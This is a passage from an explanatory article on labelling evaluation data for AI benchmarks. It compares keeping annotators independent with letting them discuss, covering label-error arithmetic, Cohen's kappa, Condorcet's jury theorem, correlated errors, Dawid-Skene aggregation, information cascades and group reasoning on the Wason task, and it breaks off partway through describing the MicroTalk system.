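# Collaborative labelling and peer interaction in building evaluation data for AI systems

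## How evaluation data are labelled and where annotators can interact

An evaluation set, or benchmark, is a fixed collection of test items on which researchers score AI systems. An item may be a question, an image, a request for a database query or a model's answer to a user. Each item normally has a reference label, the answer treated as correct, and a system's score is usually the share of items on which its output matches that label. Annotators, who may be crowdworkers, subject experts or the researchers themselves, write or check many of these labels.

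Annotators usually work alone, and the project then combines their labels by a rule such as majority vote. They can also see each other's labels, exchange reasons, discuss hard cases or write test items together. Peer interaction means any contact of this kind that can affect a label. Researchers disagree about its value. Some would keep annotators apart so that one person's mistake does not influence the others, and some would let them argue in the hope that they settle on the best-supported label. Others would record the disagreement instead of settling it, or let the people a system affects decide what the test contains.

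### From raw material to a score

Making an evaluation set takes five steps: choosing items, writing guidelines, labelling, combining the labels and scoring models. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed all five in building X-Value, a benchmark that tests whether language models can judge the values a text conveys, and describe the process in *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*.

The team collected more than 20,000 questions about public issues, in 14 languages, from sites such as Reddit and Zhihu. It paired each question with two answers, one probably acceptable and one from an "uncensored" open model. It then used three language models to give every pair an initial label of pass or reject. For each of seven topics in each language, the team drew 50 pairs: 10 that all three models had passed, 10 that all three had rejected, and 30 on which they had disagreed. Some languages lacked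 material on some topics, so the total was 4,750 items.

The way teams select items affects label quality before any annotator starts work. Many teams favour items that current models fail, since easy items no longer separate strong systems. But a model is also marked wrong when its answer is right and the reference label is wrong, so this selection collects mislabelled items along with hard ones. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) measured the effect on ImageNet-Hard, an image test of this type. On a sample of 598 images, the best model gained 10.5 points when the scoring also accepted a class on which the study's two judges agreed.

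Under X-Value's guidelines, annotators first decide whether an issue has a settled legal, scientific or ethical answer or whether reasonable views differ. They then check the answer for problems such as excuses for misconduct, missing viewpoints and invented facts, and a single problem is enough to label it "values-inappropriate". Two native speakers labelled the items in each language. They could use search engines but not language models, and the team accepted their work only if they rejected more than 95% of the items that all three models had rejected earlier.

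Where the two annotators differed, a third native speaker settled the label, which is called adjudication. Adjudication is less common than voting. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) surveyed 591 publications that introduced text datasets. Among those with several labels to combine, 34% used majority vote and 14% had a skilled person settle the items. Another 46% did not clearly report their method.

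Scoring, the last step, depends on the earlier ones. Ten leading models matched X-Value's labels on 69% to 76% of items when given only a definition of the task, and on 74% to 83% when also given the annotators' checkpoints. Some of what looks like poor judgement in a model therefore occurs because the model was not given the rules that the annotators followed.

### Checkable answers and value judgements

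Some items have an answer that anyone can check against a source, while others ask which of two things is better or whether something is acceptable. *DramaGrow* (Zhang and Su, 2026), a benchmark that tests how well AI judges assess five-episode Chinese drama scripts, keeps the two kinds separate. A fault such as a character acting on a secret that nobody has told them can be proved from the script and its written specification. Only readers' preferences can determine whether one version of a scene has livelier dialogue than another, and the benchmark collects those from a panel of five.

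The line between factual and subjective labelling tasks is not always clear. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) collects cases of disagreement on apparently factual tasks, including whether a picture of a bird counts as a "bird". It also reports an experiment in which the wording alone changed the labels. Annotators judged the same outfits against either a description or a dress code with the same content. They were less ready to say that someone had broken the dress code, a judgement with consequences for somebody, than to say that the outfit had the relevant features.

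Evaluation sets sometimes treat value judgements as if they were checkable. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that the faulty items in current benchmarks included some with no stable best answer, such as pairs of near-equivalent responses where only one was labelled "correct". An auditor can count the wrong labels on checkable items, but calling a label on a value judgement wrong first requires a standard, such as the guidelines or the views of some population. The arithmetic below assumes that a correct answer exists.

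### What wrong labels do to scores

Take a test with two possible answers in which 10% of the reference labels are wrong at random. A model that is truly right on 95% of items earns credit when both it and the label are right (85.5% of the test) and when both are wrong (0.5%). It scores 86%. A model that is truly right on 90% of items scores 82%. With true accuracy *a* and a share *e* of wrong labels, the formula is:

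measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

Random errors lower both scores and shrink the gap between them, here from five points to four. Even a perfect model would score only 90%. The errors do not favour either model, although chance can more easily reverse the narrower gap on a small test.

An error rate of 10% is plausible. In the survey by Klie and colleagues, the publications that estimated their own error rate reported 8.27% on average. Only 18% of the surveyed publications with human annotators reported an error rate. Small samples can give misleading estimates. The team behind TACRED, a dataset about relations between named entities, inspected 300 items and estimated that 6.7% were wrong. A later team inspected the whole dataset and put the figure at 23.9%.

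Wrong labels do more damage when they coincide with one model's mistakes. Suppose the test has 1,000 items, 100 of them wrongly labelled, and the weaker model makes 100 mistakes. By chance, about 10 of those mistakes would fall on wrongly labelled items and count as correct. If 60 do, the weaker model scores 92% and overtakes the better one, which still scores 86%. Any number above 30 reverses the order.

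*XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a safety test that spans several countries, flipped labels at random in 1,000 simulations. The model rankings stayed close to the original, with mean rank correlations between 0.933 and 0.975, where 1 means an identical order. The paper notes that this does not rule out systematic bias.

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found systematic errors in BIRD, a popular test of turning plain questions into database queries. One question asks about enrolment in grades 1 to 12, but the reference query counts "K-12", which includes kindergarten, so a system earns the point only if it makes the same mistake. The team corrected 100 randomly drawn items and re-scored 16 systems. Some moved by as many as nine places, and a system called CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first. In a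 sample this small, a few corrections can make closely matched systems swap places, but a gain of 19 points is too large to dismiss as an effect of sample size. Corrections changed the order much less on the ImageNet-Hard sample, where *Hard or Mislabeled?* found nearly the same rankings before and after (Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, was 0.90).

If systems score higher by matching quirks in the labels, testing them on a second set of items from the same source may not reveal it. *SALUS* (2026) compared the 30 best systems on BIRD's public items and on its hidden test items. When two systems' scores on the public items were too close to separate statistically, the two kept the same order on the hidden items far more often than chance predicts. This is consistent with the same labelling quirks affecting scores on both sets, but small real differences in skill could also explain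 it.

Annotators can also pick up a model's answers directly. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 annotators tag excerpts from community conversations by theme. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a tag needed three votes. GPT-4's tags had an F1 score of 0.47 when compared with labels from unaided annotators, and 0.79 when compared with labels from annotators who had seen its suggestions. An F1 score of 1 is a perfect match, and both missed and superfluous tags lower it. The themes are open to interpretation, so nobody can prove that the unaided labels were better. But GPT-4's tags were the same in both comparisons, so the score was higher only because the annotators' labels were different. The majority vote didn't prevent this because all five voters had seen the same suggestions.

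### Cohen's kappa

When no answer key exists, projects often judge their labels by how far annotators agree. Raw agreement is a poor guide, because two people who both say "safe" most of the time will often coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which two annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each used the labels as often as before but handed them out at random. Suppose they judge 100 model answers:

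| | Annotator B: safe | Annotator B: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator A: safe | 60 | 10 |
| Annotator A: unsafe | 10 | 20 |

The annotators agree on 80 of the 100 answers, so *p*ₒ is 0.80. Each labels 70 answers "safe" and 30 "unsafe", so chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Kappa is 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52, which means the annotators achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

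Kappa depends heavily on the balance of labels. If both annotators had said "safe" on 90 answers and "unsafe" on 2, with 4 disagreements each way, raw agreement would rise to 0.92 and kappa would fall to 0.29. A common scale calls values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", but Klie and colleagues point out that such bands have no theoretical foundation. For larger groups of annotators, projects use related measures such as Fleiss' kappa.

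Kappa measures how much annotators agree with each other, not whether their labels are correct. Two people who share a misreading can reach a kappa of 1 on labels that are all wrong. BIRD's makers used double-blind annotation followed by expert review, yet Jin and colleagues found faults, including ambiguous questions, in 52.8% of the 498 distinct items in an official subset. Annotators can also agree because something has influenced them all in the same way. When Schroeder and colleagues highlighted GPT-4's suggestions on the screen in advance, all five annotators endorsed 38% of them, compared with 8% among annotators who had not seen the suggestions. Low agreement may result from careless work or from items on which careful people disagree.

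### Degrees of peer interaction

At one end of the range, annotators have no contact about the items. Zhang and Su took this approach for DramaGrow, using a panel of five people who were not benchmark authors. For each pair of scripts, the annotators independently chose a version, gave a reason and quoted a line as evidence, without knowing which model had written each script. Nobody changed a label afterwards. In the main set of 135 pairs, 114 drew at least four votes for one version and received a reference label. The other 21 split three to two, and the benchmark keeps their votes but excludes these pairs from the accuracy score. With the four-vote threshold, removing any one annotator would still leave a majority, whereas a three-to-two result could become a tie. Because the annotators work separately, unrelated mistakes may also cancel out in the vote.

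The smallest step away from this is to let annotators see each other's labels. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on toxic comments, annotators reviewed the items they had labelled differently and classified each difference. Before the review, they had given exactly the same answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected slips and set aside cases where they thought both labels were true, the figure was at least 72% for every question. Much of the apparent disagreement was therefore not real disagreement, although people who see a colleague's label may also give way to it. X-Value instead uses a third annotator to settle differences, so the original two never confer. If the two labels can't be reconciled, the team discards and replaces the item, and loses any information the disagreement held.

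Exchanging written reasons also gives annotators an argument to weigh. In X-Value, language models take the peer's place. Five models rechecked the answers that annotators had passed, and if at least four objected, the annotators received the models' feedback and looked again. Because only passed answers were rechecked, the process could move labels only towards "inappropriate". Two of the five reviewing models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, were also among the ten that the benchmark later ranked, which risks the shared errors described above. The ranking shows no sign of crude favouritism, since GPT-5.2 came last when the models had the checkpoints.

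In live discussion, annotators can answer each other, but they also learn who is confident and who is senior. Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) used live discussion to build *AgentCollabBench*, a benchmark of 900 tasks on how teams of AI agents fail, for example by spreading a false claim from one agent to the next. Two annotators from a group of seven, all co-authors of the paper, reviewed each task separately. The team then discussed conflicting labels and dropped any task on which it could not reach consensus.

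Agreeing on guidelines has a wider effect than discussing one item, because a new rule affects every later label. To check the labels for agent behaviour in AgentCollabBench, two annotators labelled 60 items, discussed their disagreements and clarified the instructions, then labelled 120 more under the revised rules. On a final batch of 120 they agreed 87.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.739. They had already talked through their differences, so strangers with the same written instructions might agree less. In one of the cases that stayed hard, an agent had received a false statement about which network port two programs used, and it asked whether traffic on that port ran both ways. One annotator took the question as doubt, but the published verdict is that the agent had accepted the falsehood, because its whole plan relied on that port.

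Annotators interact most fully when they write the items together, deciding as a group what to ask and what counts as correct. None of these three benchmarks was written this way. In AgentCollabBench, a single annotator wrote each of the 39 seed tasks, a second checked it, and a language model drafted the remaining tasks.

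## The case for keeping annotators apart

Defenders of independence argue that several annotators are better than one because they make different mistakes, which partly cancel when a project combines their labels. Contact between annotators makes their mistakes more alike, so fewer cancel. Hastie, Burrows and Xia (2016), in *Information-Pooling in Wisdom of Crowds Judgments*, describe the extreme form of this position, which is to ask a large and varied group of informed people who have not influenced each other, then take their average or majority vote. A project that collects separate labels first can also hold a discussion later, but once annotators have seen a colleague's answer, nobody can recover the labels they would have given alone.

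### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical basis for keeping annotators apart is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. It assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that the voters are independent, so learning that one voter is right doesn't change the chance that another is. Then the chance that the majority is right rises as the group grows (through odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to repeated tosses of a coin biased towards the truth.

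With five annotators, the majority is right when three, four or all five of them are right:

P(majority right) = 10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

The 10 is the number of ways to pick which three annotators are right, and the 5 is the number of ways to pick four. If each annotator is right 70% of the time, the three terms are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, and the majority is right 83.7% of the time. The majority would be right 78.4% of the time with three such annotators and 92.2% with eleven. A project can therefore get better labels by paying for more annotators, without finding better ones.

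By the same arithmetic, majority voting lowers accuracy when annotators are usually wrong. If each annotator is right 40% of the time, a majority of five is right only 31.7% of the time.

### The cost of correlated errors

Errors are correlated when annotators tend to make them on the same items. To see what this costs, score each label 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let *v* be the variance of that score and *r* the correlation between any two annotators' scores. The share of *n* annotators who are wrong on an item then has the variance

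(*v* / *n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With no correlation this is *v*/*n*, which shrinks steadily as annotators join. The extra term appears because each annotator's errors also vary together with those of the *n* − 1 others. A group of *m* independent annotators would have a variance of *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent annotators that the real group is worth:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

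Ten annotators with an error correlation *r* of 0.3 are worth about 2.7 independent ones (10 / 3.7). As the group grows, this equivalent number, *m*, approaches 1/*r*, so at that correlation no group is worth more than about 3.3 independent annotators.

| Annotators | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
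| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

The formula assumes that every pair of annotators is equally correlated, and it measures how much information the group holds without directly giving the accuracy of its vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured both for a panel of nine language models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The average error correlation on the main dataset was 0.39, so the panel held only as much information as 2.2 independent voters. Its majority vote matched the reference label on 72% of items, compared with about 94% for simulated judges with the same individual error patterns but no correlation. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

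Human labels did better in the same study, where ten of them were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset. The formula gives a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16 for those figures. This estimate is rougher than the one for the models because Kohli drew the ten labels at random from a pool of 100 per item instead of following ten particular people. Kohli also counted a label as an error whenever it differed from the pool's majority, although some of the labels counted as errors on an ambiguous sentence are reasonable readings.

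Annotators who are kept apart still make correlated errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry calls it a "tempting mistake" to think that voters who never influence each other must be statistically independent. They see the same evidence and share a language and training, any of which can mislead them all at once. Suppose that 80% of items are straightforward and 20% are misleading, and that each annotator labels 80% of the straightforward items and 30% of the misleading ones correctly. Average accuracy is 70%, as in Condorcet's example. Even if the annotators never speak, their errors have a correlation of 0.19, because a mistake by one makes it more likely that the item is misleading and that others will get it wrong too.

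Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that jurors' votes are not independent given the truth, because jurors respond to the evidence they are shown and have no direct access to the facts of the crime. Annotators who read the same item under the same guidelines are in a similar position.

Defenders of separation can accept that annotators already share some errors, and they argue that this gives a project even more reason not to add to them. If contact raised the correlation between annotators' errors from 0.1 to 0.3, a project paying for ten annotators would get the equivalent of 2.7 independent ones instead of 5.3.

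### The Dawid-Skene model

Majority vote gives a careless annotator the same weight as a careful one. In 1979 Dawid and Skene proposed a way to weight annotators by reliability without an answer key. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), the original problem was working out patients' true responses from recorded answers.

The Dawid-Skene model describes each annotator with a confusion matrix, a table of how often that person gives each label when a given label is true. The usual procedure starts from provisional labels, such as the majority's, and estimates each person's table by comparing their answers with these labels. It then recalculates the probability of each label on each item, giving more weight to people whose tables look reliable. It uses these probabilities to re-estimate the tables, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change.

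For example, suppose annotator A is right 90% of the time, annotators B and C are each right 60% of the time, and the two possible labels are equally common. A labels an answer unsafe, while B and C label it safe. A majority vote would label it safe. But A's label gives odds of 9 to 1 that the answer is unsafe, while B's and C's labels each give odds of 1.5 to 1 that it is safe, or 2.25 to 1 when multiplied together. The combined odds are therefore 4 to 1 that the answer is unsafe.

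*Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) tested the model on four language datasets. The model made no difference on two where annotators were already accurate. On a dataset about whether one sentence implies another, it raised accuracy from 90% to 92%. The largest gain, from 88% to 94%, came on data from an online game, where a few skilled players had done much of the work and many weak ones had done the rest. Some players gave nearly every item the same label. The model could give their labels no weight, because a label given regardless of the truth carries no information.

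Projects still use independent labelling. For *Anti-establishment sentiment on TikTok* (2025), three people independently labelled each video-comment pair. Of the rules tested for combining their labels, Dawid-Skene best matched a small set of checked videos, although only 55.6% of its positive labels were correct.

The multiplication in the example is valid only if the annotators' errors are independent once the true label is fixed, which the model assumes throughout. Suppose B and C are each right 80% of the time. Each of their labels counts 4 to 1, so together they count 16 to 1, which outweighs A's 9 to 1, and the model outputs "safe". If C had copied B, however, C's label would add no information, and "unsafe" would be the better answer, by 9 to 4. The model would give the wrong answer even with correct accuracy figures, because it would count one opinion twice. In practice, the model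 also estimates reliability from agreement, so copying would make B and C look more accurate than they are.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, prove that adding judges does not always solve the problem. In their construction, every judge is better than chance, but on some items the judges tend to make the same mistake together. A rule that assumes independence treats this agreement as strong evidence and gets a fixed share of items wrong however many judges vote, whereas a rule that uses the true pattern of dependence makes almost no errors. Consistent with this, Kohli found that Dawid-Skene scored 70.7% with the nine correlated models on the main dataset, slightly below the plain majority vote.

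An alternative to keeping annotators apart is to model the dependence between their errors. Balasubramanian and colleagues do this for panels of language models and report better labels than the classical methods on three real datasets. This requires estimating how annotators' errors are correlated, which is hard when each person labels only a few items. If the error rates are already known, they can be used to correct the share of items flagged. For example, if an annotator flags 90% of unsafe items and 10% of safe ones, and flags 34% of a batch, the true share of unsafe items must be 30%, since 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.34. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that this type of correction does not need independence. However, it gives only the proportion of unsafe items and does not identify which ones are unsafe. Other recent methods still require annotators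 to work separately. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025), for example, lists "independent coding" among its formal conditions.

### What happens when people see others' estimates

Defenders of independence most readily cite an experiment by Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), reported in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. The experiment placed 144 students in Zurich in groups of 12, with each student in a separate cubicle. The students gave five successive estimates for each of six factual questions about Switzerland, such as the length of its border with Italy and the number of murders in 2006. After each round, they saw the group's average on some questions, everyone's estimates on others, and nothing on the rest. They were paid only for accuracy, so nobody earned more by agreeing with the group.

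The estimates drew together when students could see the others' answers, and hardly moved when they could not. The error of the group's combined estimate changed only slightly. An identity connects these results:

average individual error = error of the group's average + diversity

The group's error, the average individual error and the diversity are all squared quantities, and diversity is the variance of the estimates. If the truth is 12 and two people guess 6 and 14, their average of 10 has an error of 4, the diversity is 16 and the average individual error is 20. If both then move to 10, the diversity falls to 0 and the average individual error to 4, but the error of the group's average is still 4. Similarly, the students in the experiment tended to get closer to the truth as individuals, but the group gained almost nothing.

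The group lost a reliable signal of its own uncertainty. Lorenz and colleagues counted how many of the 12 estimates lay on each side of the truth and took the smaller number as a score. A score of 6 means that the truth is in the middle of the estimates, and 0 means that it lies outside their range. Seeing others' answers lowered the score by about one. The students who saw them also became more confident than those who had seen nothing. The equivalent in a labelling project would be a rise in kappa with no improvement in the labels.

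The results are weaker evidence that contact makes the answer itself worse. The group error fell a little, especially among students who saw the average. Lorenz and colleagues attribute this to the kind of question asked. Most students guessed too low, but a few guessed far too high and pulled up the average. For the murder question, the true number was 198 and the first guesses averaged 838. Seeing such a high average pushed low guesses up, towards the truth. The students also saw only numbers, without reasons, on questions that few of them could answer well. According to *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (2022), some later studies found large benefits for groups and individuals, while others found herding and systematic bias.

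Hastie and colleagues tested whether sharing reasons would help. About 300 Chicago students worked in teams of three on ten questions, most of them chosen because team members were likely to know different things. One was how many stations the city's elevated railway has. In some teams the members worked alone, in others they saw each other's answers, and in others they also exchanged written insights. Answers converged most when the students gave reasons. Accuracy differed reliably between the three arrangements on only three of the ten questions, and the researchers called their conclusions on accuracy "disappointing". This is modest evidence, from a draft with the analysis still under way, but it gives no sign that exchanging reasons reliably makes up for the loss of independence.

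### Information cascades and hidden profiles

When annotators work in sequence and can see earlier labels, a few early mistakes can decide the result. Suppose each annotator forms a private impression that is right 70% of the time, and the first labels according to that impression. If the second agrees, a third whose impression differs can reasonably conclude that the other two are right. Every later annotator is in the same position. Economists call this an information cascade. From the third label on, the annotators add no information, because they would have given the same label whatever they privately thought.

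If the first two annotators disagree, their labels cancel out and the process starts again with the next pair. Both members of a pair are right with probability 0.49 and both are wrong with probability 0.09, so the sequence settles on the wrong label in 0.09 / 0.58, or 15.5%, of cases. A hundred annotators in a cascade are therefore right about 84.5% of the time, barely better than the 83.7% for a majority vote of five people working separately. Anyone who sees only the finished labels will see near-unanimous agreement among the hundred.

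This happens even though everyone is reasoning sensibly and wants to be right, and conformity adds to it. *A normative theory of luck* distinguishes people who set aside their own belief because they think others know more from those who do so because they feel uncomfortable opposing the crowd. Early opinions may matter even more where no correct answer exists. Lorenz and colleagues cite an experiment with an artificial music market, in which almost any song of average quality could become a hit once listeners saw how often others had downloaded it.

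Live discussion avoids the fixed order of a cascade, but it can fail when the facts that point to the right answer are spread across the group so that no member has enough of them. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. Imagine three annotators choosing between two model answers, X and Y. All three know the same two points in favour of X, and each has also noticed a different fault in it. If every point counts equally, each annotator sees two points for X and one against, and prefers X. Together they know of two points for X and three against, so they should choose Y. If they spend the discussion on the two points they all know, they will confirm X and become more certain of it because the others gave the same reasons.

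Hidden profiles are an awkward example for defenders of separation, because a vote fails here too, with all three annotators choosing X without ever meeting. Hastie and colleagues present the design as a main argument for discussion, since only an exchange of evidence can uncover the answer. The case for separation is that discussion makes people's answers more alike without guaranteeing that they exchange evidence. Some designs are meant to combine the benefits of discussion and separation by letting people talk in small groups that have no contact with each other.

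### Peer effects on labelling work

Contact can also change how much work annotators do. *Wielding Peer Effects in Online Production* (Horton and Zeckhauser, 2018) reports four field experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The workers added descriptive labels to photographs and did not know they were in an experiment.

The first experiment tested the effect of the employer's example. Workers who saw a sample with nine labels wrote 4.6 labels on average, compared with 2.6 for those who saw a sample with two. More of them also left without writing any (14, compared with 5). In the second experiment, workers labelled a photograph and then judged a colleague's work. Half of them recommended paying a colleague who had written one label, while over 90% recommended paying one who had written twelve. Workers who had written more labels judged colleagues more harshly.

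The third experiment added another photograph after the review. Workers who had reviewed a colleague with two labels wrote an average of five on the new photograph, and those who had reviewed a colleague with eleven wrote about two more. One explanation is that they had learned what the employer wanted. The fourth experiment tested this by telling everyone to write exactly two labels and repeating the instruction above each photograph. Of the 155 workers who obeyed the first time, at least 90% did so again after reviewing a colleague who had also obeyed. After reviewing one who had written eleven, only about 70% did. Nearly all of the others wrote too many.

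These experiments are a warning for anyone building an evaluation set, although they counted labels without checking whether they were correct, and extra labels may be welcome in a photograph collection. Many projects have annotators check each other's work as quality control and regard the checking as separate from the labelling. In the fourth experiment, a sizeable minority of participants went against a written rule after seeing a colleague's output just once. Similarly, a reviewer told to flag only serious faults may start flagging every small one after seeing a colleague do so.

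### When most annotators are wrong

Separation protects a majority from being talked out of its answer, whether or not that answer is correct. In the earlier example of straightforward and misleading items, annotators are right 70% of the time on average. A vote of five raises accuracy on the straightforward items from 80% to 94% but lowers it on the misleading ones from 30% to 16%. Overall accuracy is 78.6%, below the 83.7% that Condorcet's formula gives for annotators who are right 70% of the time on every item. With many more annotators, overall accuracy settles at about 80%, because the vote is then wrong on nearly every misleading item.

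The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry traces this to a tension between the theorem's two conditions. Independence is plausible only for items of a single kind, with all shared influences held fixed. But some kinds of item mislead most people, and for those the other condition, that each voter is more often right than wrong, fails. The entry therefore defends the weaker claim that larger groups are more reliable overall if voters face helpful evidence more often than misleading evidence, and rejects the idea that a very large group is infallible.

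Weighting annotators by reliability does not remove this limit. If four out of five people regularly misread "K-12" as grades 1 to 12, the Dawid-Skene procedure will rate the fifth as the unreliable one. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* explains that, with two possible labels, swapping "true" and "false" throughout, along with each annotator's error rates, leaves the predicted answers unchanged. The labels alone therefore cannot show whether the majority is mostly right or mostly wrong, so the analyst has to assume that annotators are better than chance. To catch the items where that assumption fails, a project needs evidence from outside the vote, such as a checked source or the dissenter's reasons. Advocates of discussion have built systems for those items.

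## The case for letting annotators discuss

Advocates of discussion start with the items that voting gets wrong. Giving a reason can correct a label when adding another vote would not, because the other annotators can check the reason. An annotator who points out that "K-12" includes kindergarten may change the label even if four colleagues initially disagree.

In *Pre-screening workers to overcome bias amplification in online labour markets*, online workers separately judged logical arguments in which the correct answer conflicted with common beliefs. When the researchers combined the workers' answers by majority vote, larger groups scored worse than smaller ones. Larger groups did better only among workers who had passed a test of reflective thinking, because most of those workers already favoured the correct answers.

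### How one correct person can move a group

Psychologists say "truth wins" when one correct member of a group persuades the rest. According to *The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion*, this happens when the members share enough concepts for one of them to demonstrate that an answer is right or wrong. The strength of the argument, not the speaker's confidence, predicts whether the majority gives way. The review *Making better decisions in groups* similarly concludes that a well-argued opinion generally sways people more than a confident one, because arguing reveals the evidence behind each view.

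Teammates' reasons may have helped so little in the teams that Hastie and colleagues studied because a teammate could offer a useful fact but could rarely prove which answer was right.

In the earlier example of straightforward and misleading items, a majority vote of five annotators is right 78.6% of the time. If one correct annotator could always persuade the others, the group would be wrong only when all five started out wrong, and its accuracy would rise to 96.6%. On the misleading items alone, which each annotator has a 70% chance of getting wrong, accuracy would rise from 16% to 83% (1 − 0.7⁵).

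But bad arguments also persuade people. In the example, a correct minority faces a mistaken majority on 18% of items, while a mistaken minority faces a correct majority on 52%. If minorities sometimes win and the majority's answer otherwise stands, correct minorities must win at nearly three times the rate of mistaken ones before discussion improves on the vote. Discussion is much more likely to help on the misleading items, where a correct minority appears on 67% of items and a mistaken one on 16%. It therefore suits hard items better than a whole dataset.

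### The four-card problem

The best-known demonstration uses a logic puzzle called the Wason selection task. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, K, 4 and 7. Participants must choose the cards that would test whether every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The correct choice is A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. The 4 is tempting because the rule mentions even numbers, but nothing behind it could break the rule. The answer is hard to find but easy to check once somebody explains it. *Due deference to denialism* cites research in which about 10% of people solved the puzzle alone and about 70% did so in groups that exchanged reasons.

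Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos (2023) collected 500 online group conversations about this puzzle in *DeliData*. The groups had two to five members (*The effect of diversity on group decision-making*, 2024), and most came from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person first submitted an answer alone. The group then talked in a chat box for a suggested five to seven minutes, and everyone submitted again. A correct answer earned a bonus.

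After discussion, the share of fully correct answers rose from 11% to 33%. In a small pilot with volunteers from a university psychology department, it rose from 19% to 57%, closer to the results of the earlier research. The researchers also gave partial credit, a quarter of a point for each card that a person rightly turned or rightly left alone. On that measure, 64% of the groups had a higher average score after the discussion than when their members had worked alone.

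In 43.8% of the groups that ended with at least one correct member, nobody had the correct answer before the discussion. A rule for combining the first answers could have produced those solutions only by piecing them together card by card. In another 35%, a member who was already correct convinced at least one other person, and in the remaining 21.2% the number of correct members did not change. The paper is unclear about what the last two percentages are shares of, but the three add up to 100%. In 4% of all conversations, the group talked somebody out of the correct answer.

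The 64% figure depends on the partial credit. A person who starts with A and 4 and then drops the 4 gains a quarter of a point without solving the puzzle. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, re-scored 100 of the groups, counting only fully correct answers, and found that 41% improved and 4% got worse. All members agreed on the correct cards in 11% of the groups and on wrong cards in 13%. Unanimity was rare partly because about a fifth of the participants never posted a message. A project that took agreement after discussion as proof of a correct label would have accepted a wrong answer from slightly more than half of the unanimous groups.

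Karadzhov and colleagues had no comparison group that reconsidered the puzzle alone, and a second look can help by itself. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), human annotators' answers improved and became more similar when they revised either their own earlier answer or a peer's. *Correct Me if I'm Wrong* did include people who tried again alone, on a reasoning problem about stabilising the climate. Their success rate stayed at 38%, while groups reached 75%. Pairs agreed on the correct answer 65% of the time, but when the researchers then asked each member privately, only 52.5% gave it, the same share as before they talked. Some had evidently gone along with an answer they did not believe.

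The gain also varies with the problem. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* reports only a modest benefit from group discussion of logical arguments with factual content, much smaller than on the four-card problem. The four-card problem, which has a short proof that needs no special knowledge, is therefore close to a best case for discussion.

### MicroTalk: one written counter-argument

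Between 2016 and 2018, several research teams built labelling systems in which paid online annotators exchanged reasons for their answers. The experiments are dated. They took place before annotators could consult a capable language model, and a project would now probably try to automate some of the tasks, such as reading number plates, before giving them to people. But the experiments are still useful for how they arranged the exchange and what they measured.

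In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) had annotators decide whether a sentence shows that a person has lived in a certain place. Some of the official guidelines are surprising. Working somewhere does not count as living there, but an annotator may assume that a national official has lived in the country he or she serves. One sentence mentioned "Bush and his secretary of state" but not where Bush lived. A weak argument for "true" was "He was president", whereas a good one was that a man with a secretary of state must be a national official, so the rule applies.

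The system has three steps:

1. **Assess.** The annotator reads the item and answers true or false.
2. **Justify.** The first person to give each answer also writes down a reason for it.
3. **Reconsider.** An annotator whose answer conflicts with a stored reason reads that reason, then keeps or changes the answer.

If the first dissenter changes sides after reading the opposing argument, the system discards the dissenter's own reason. The annotators never meet, because each one responds to text an earlier person wrote. Five annotators who all agree complete six small tasks in total, five labels and the first person's justification. Five who split three to two may need ten, so most of the extra work goes to disputed items.

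The order of the steps seems to matter. In an early version, annotators read arguments for both sides before giving any answer and were no more likely to be right than people who had read none.

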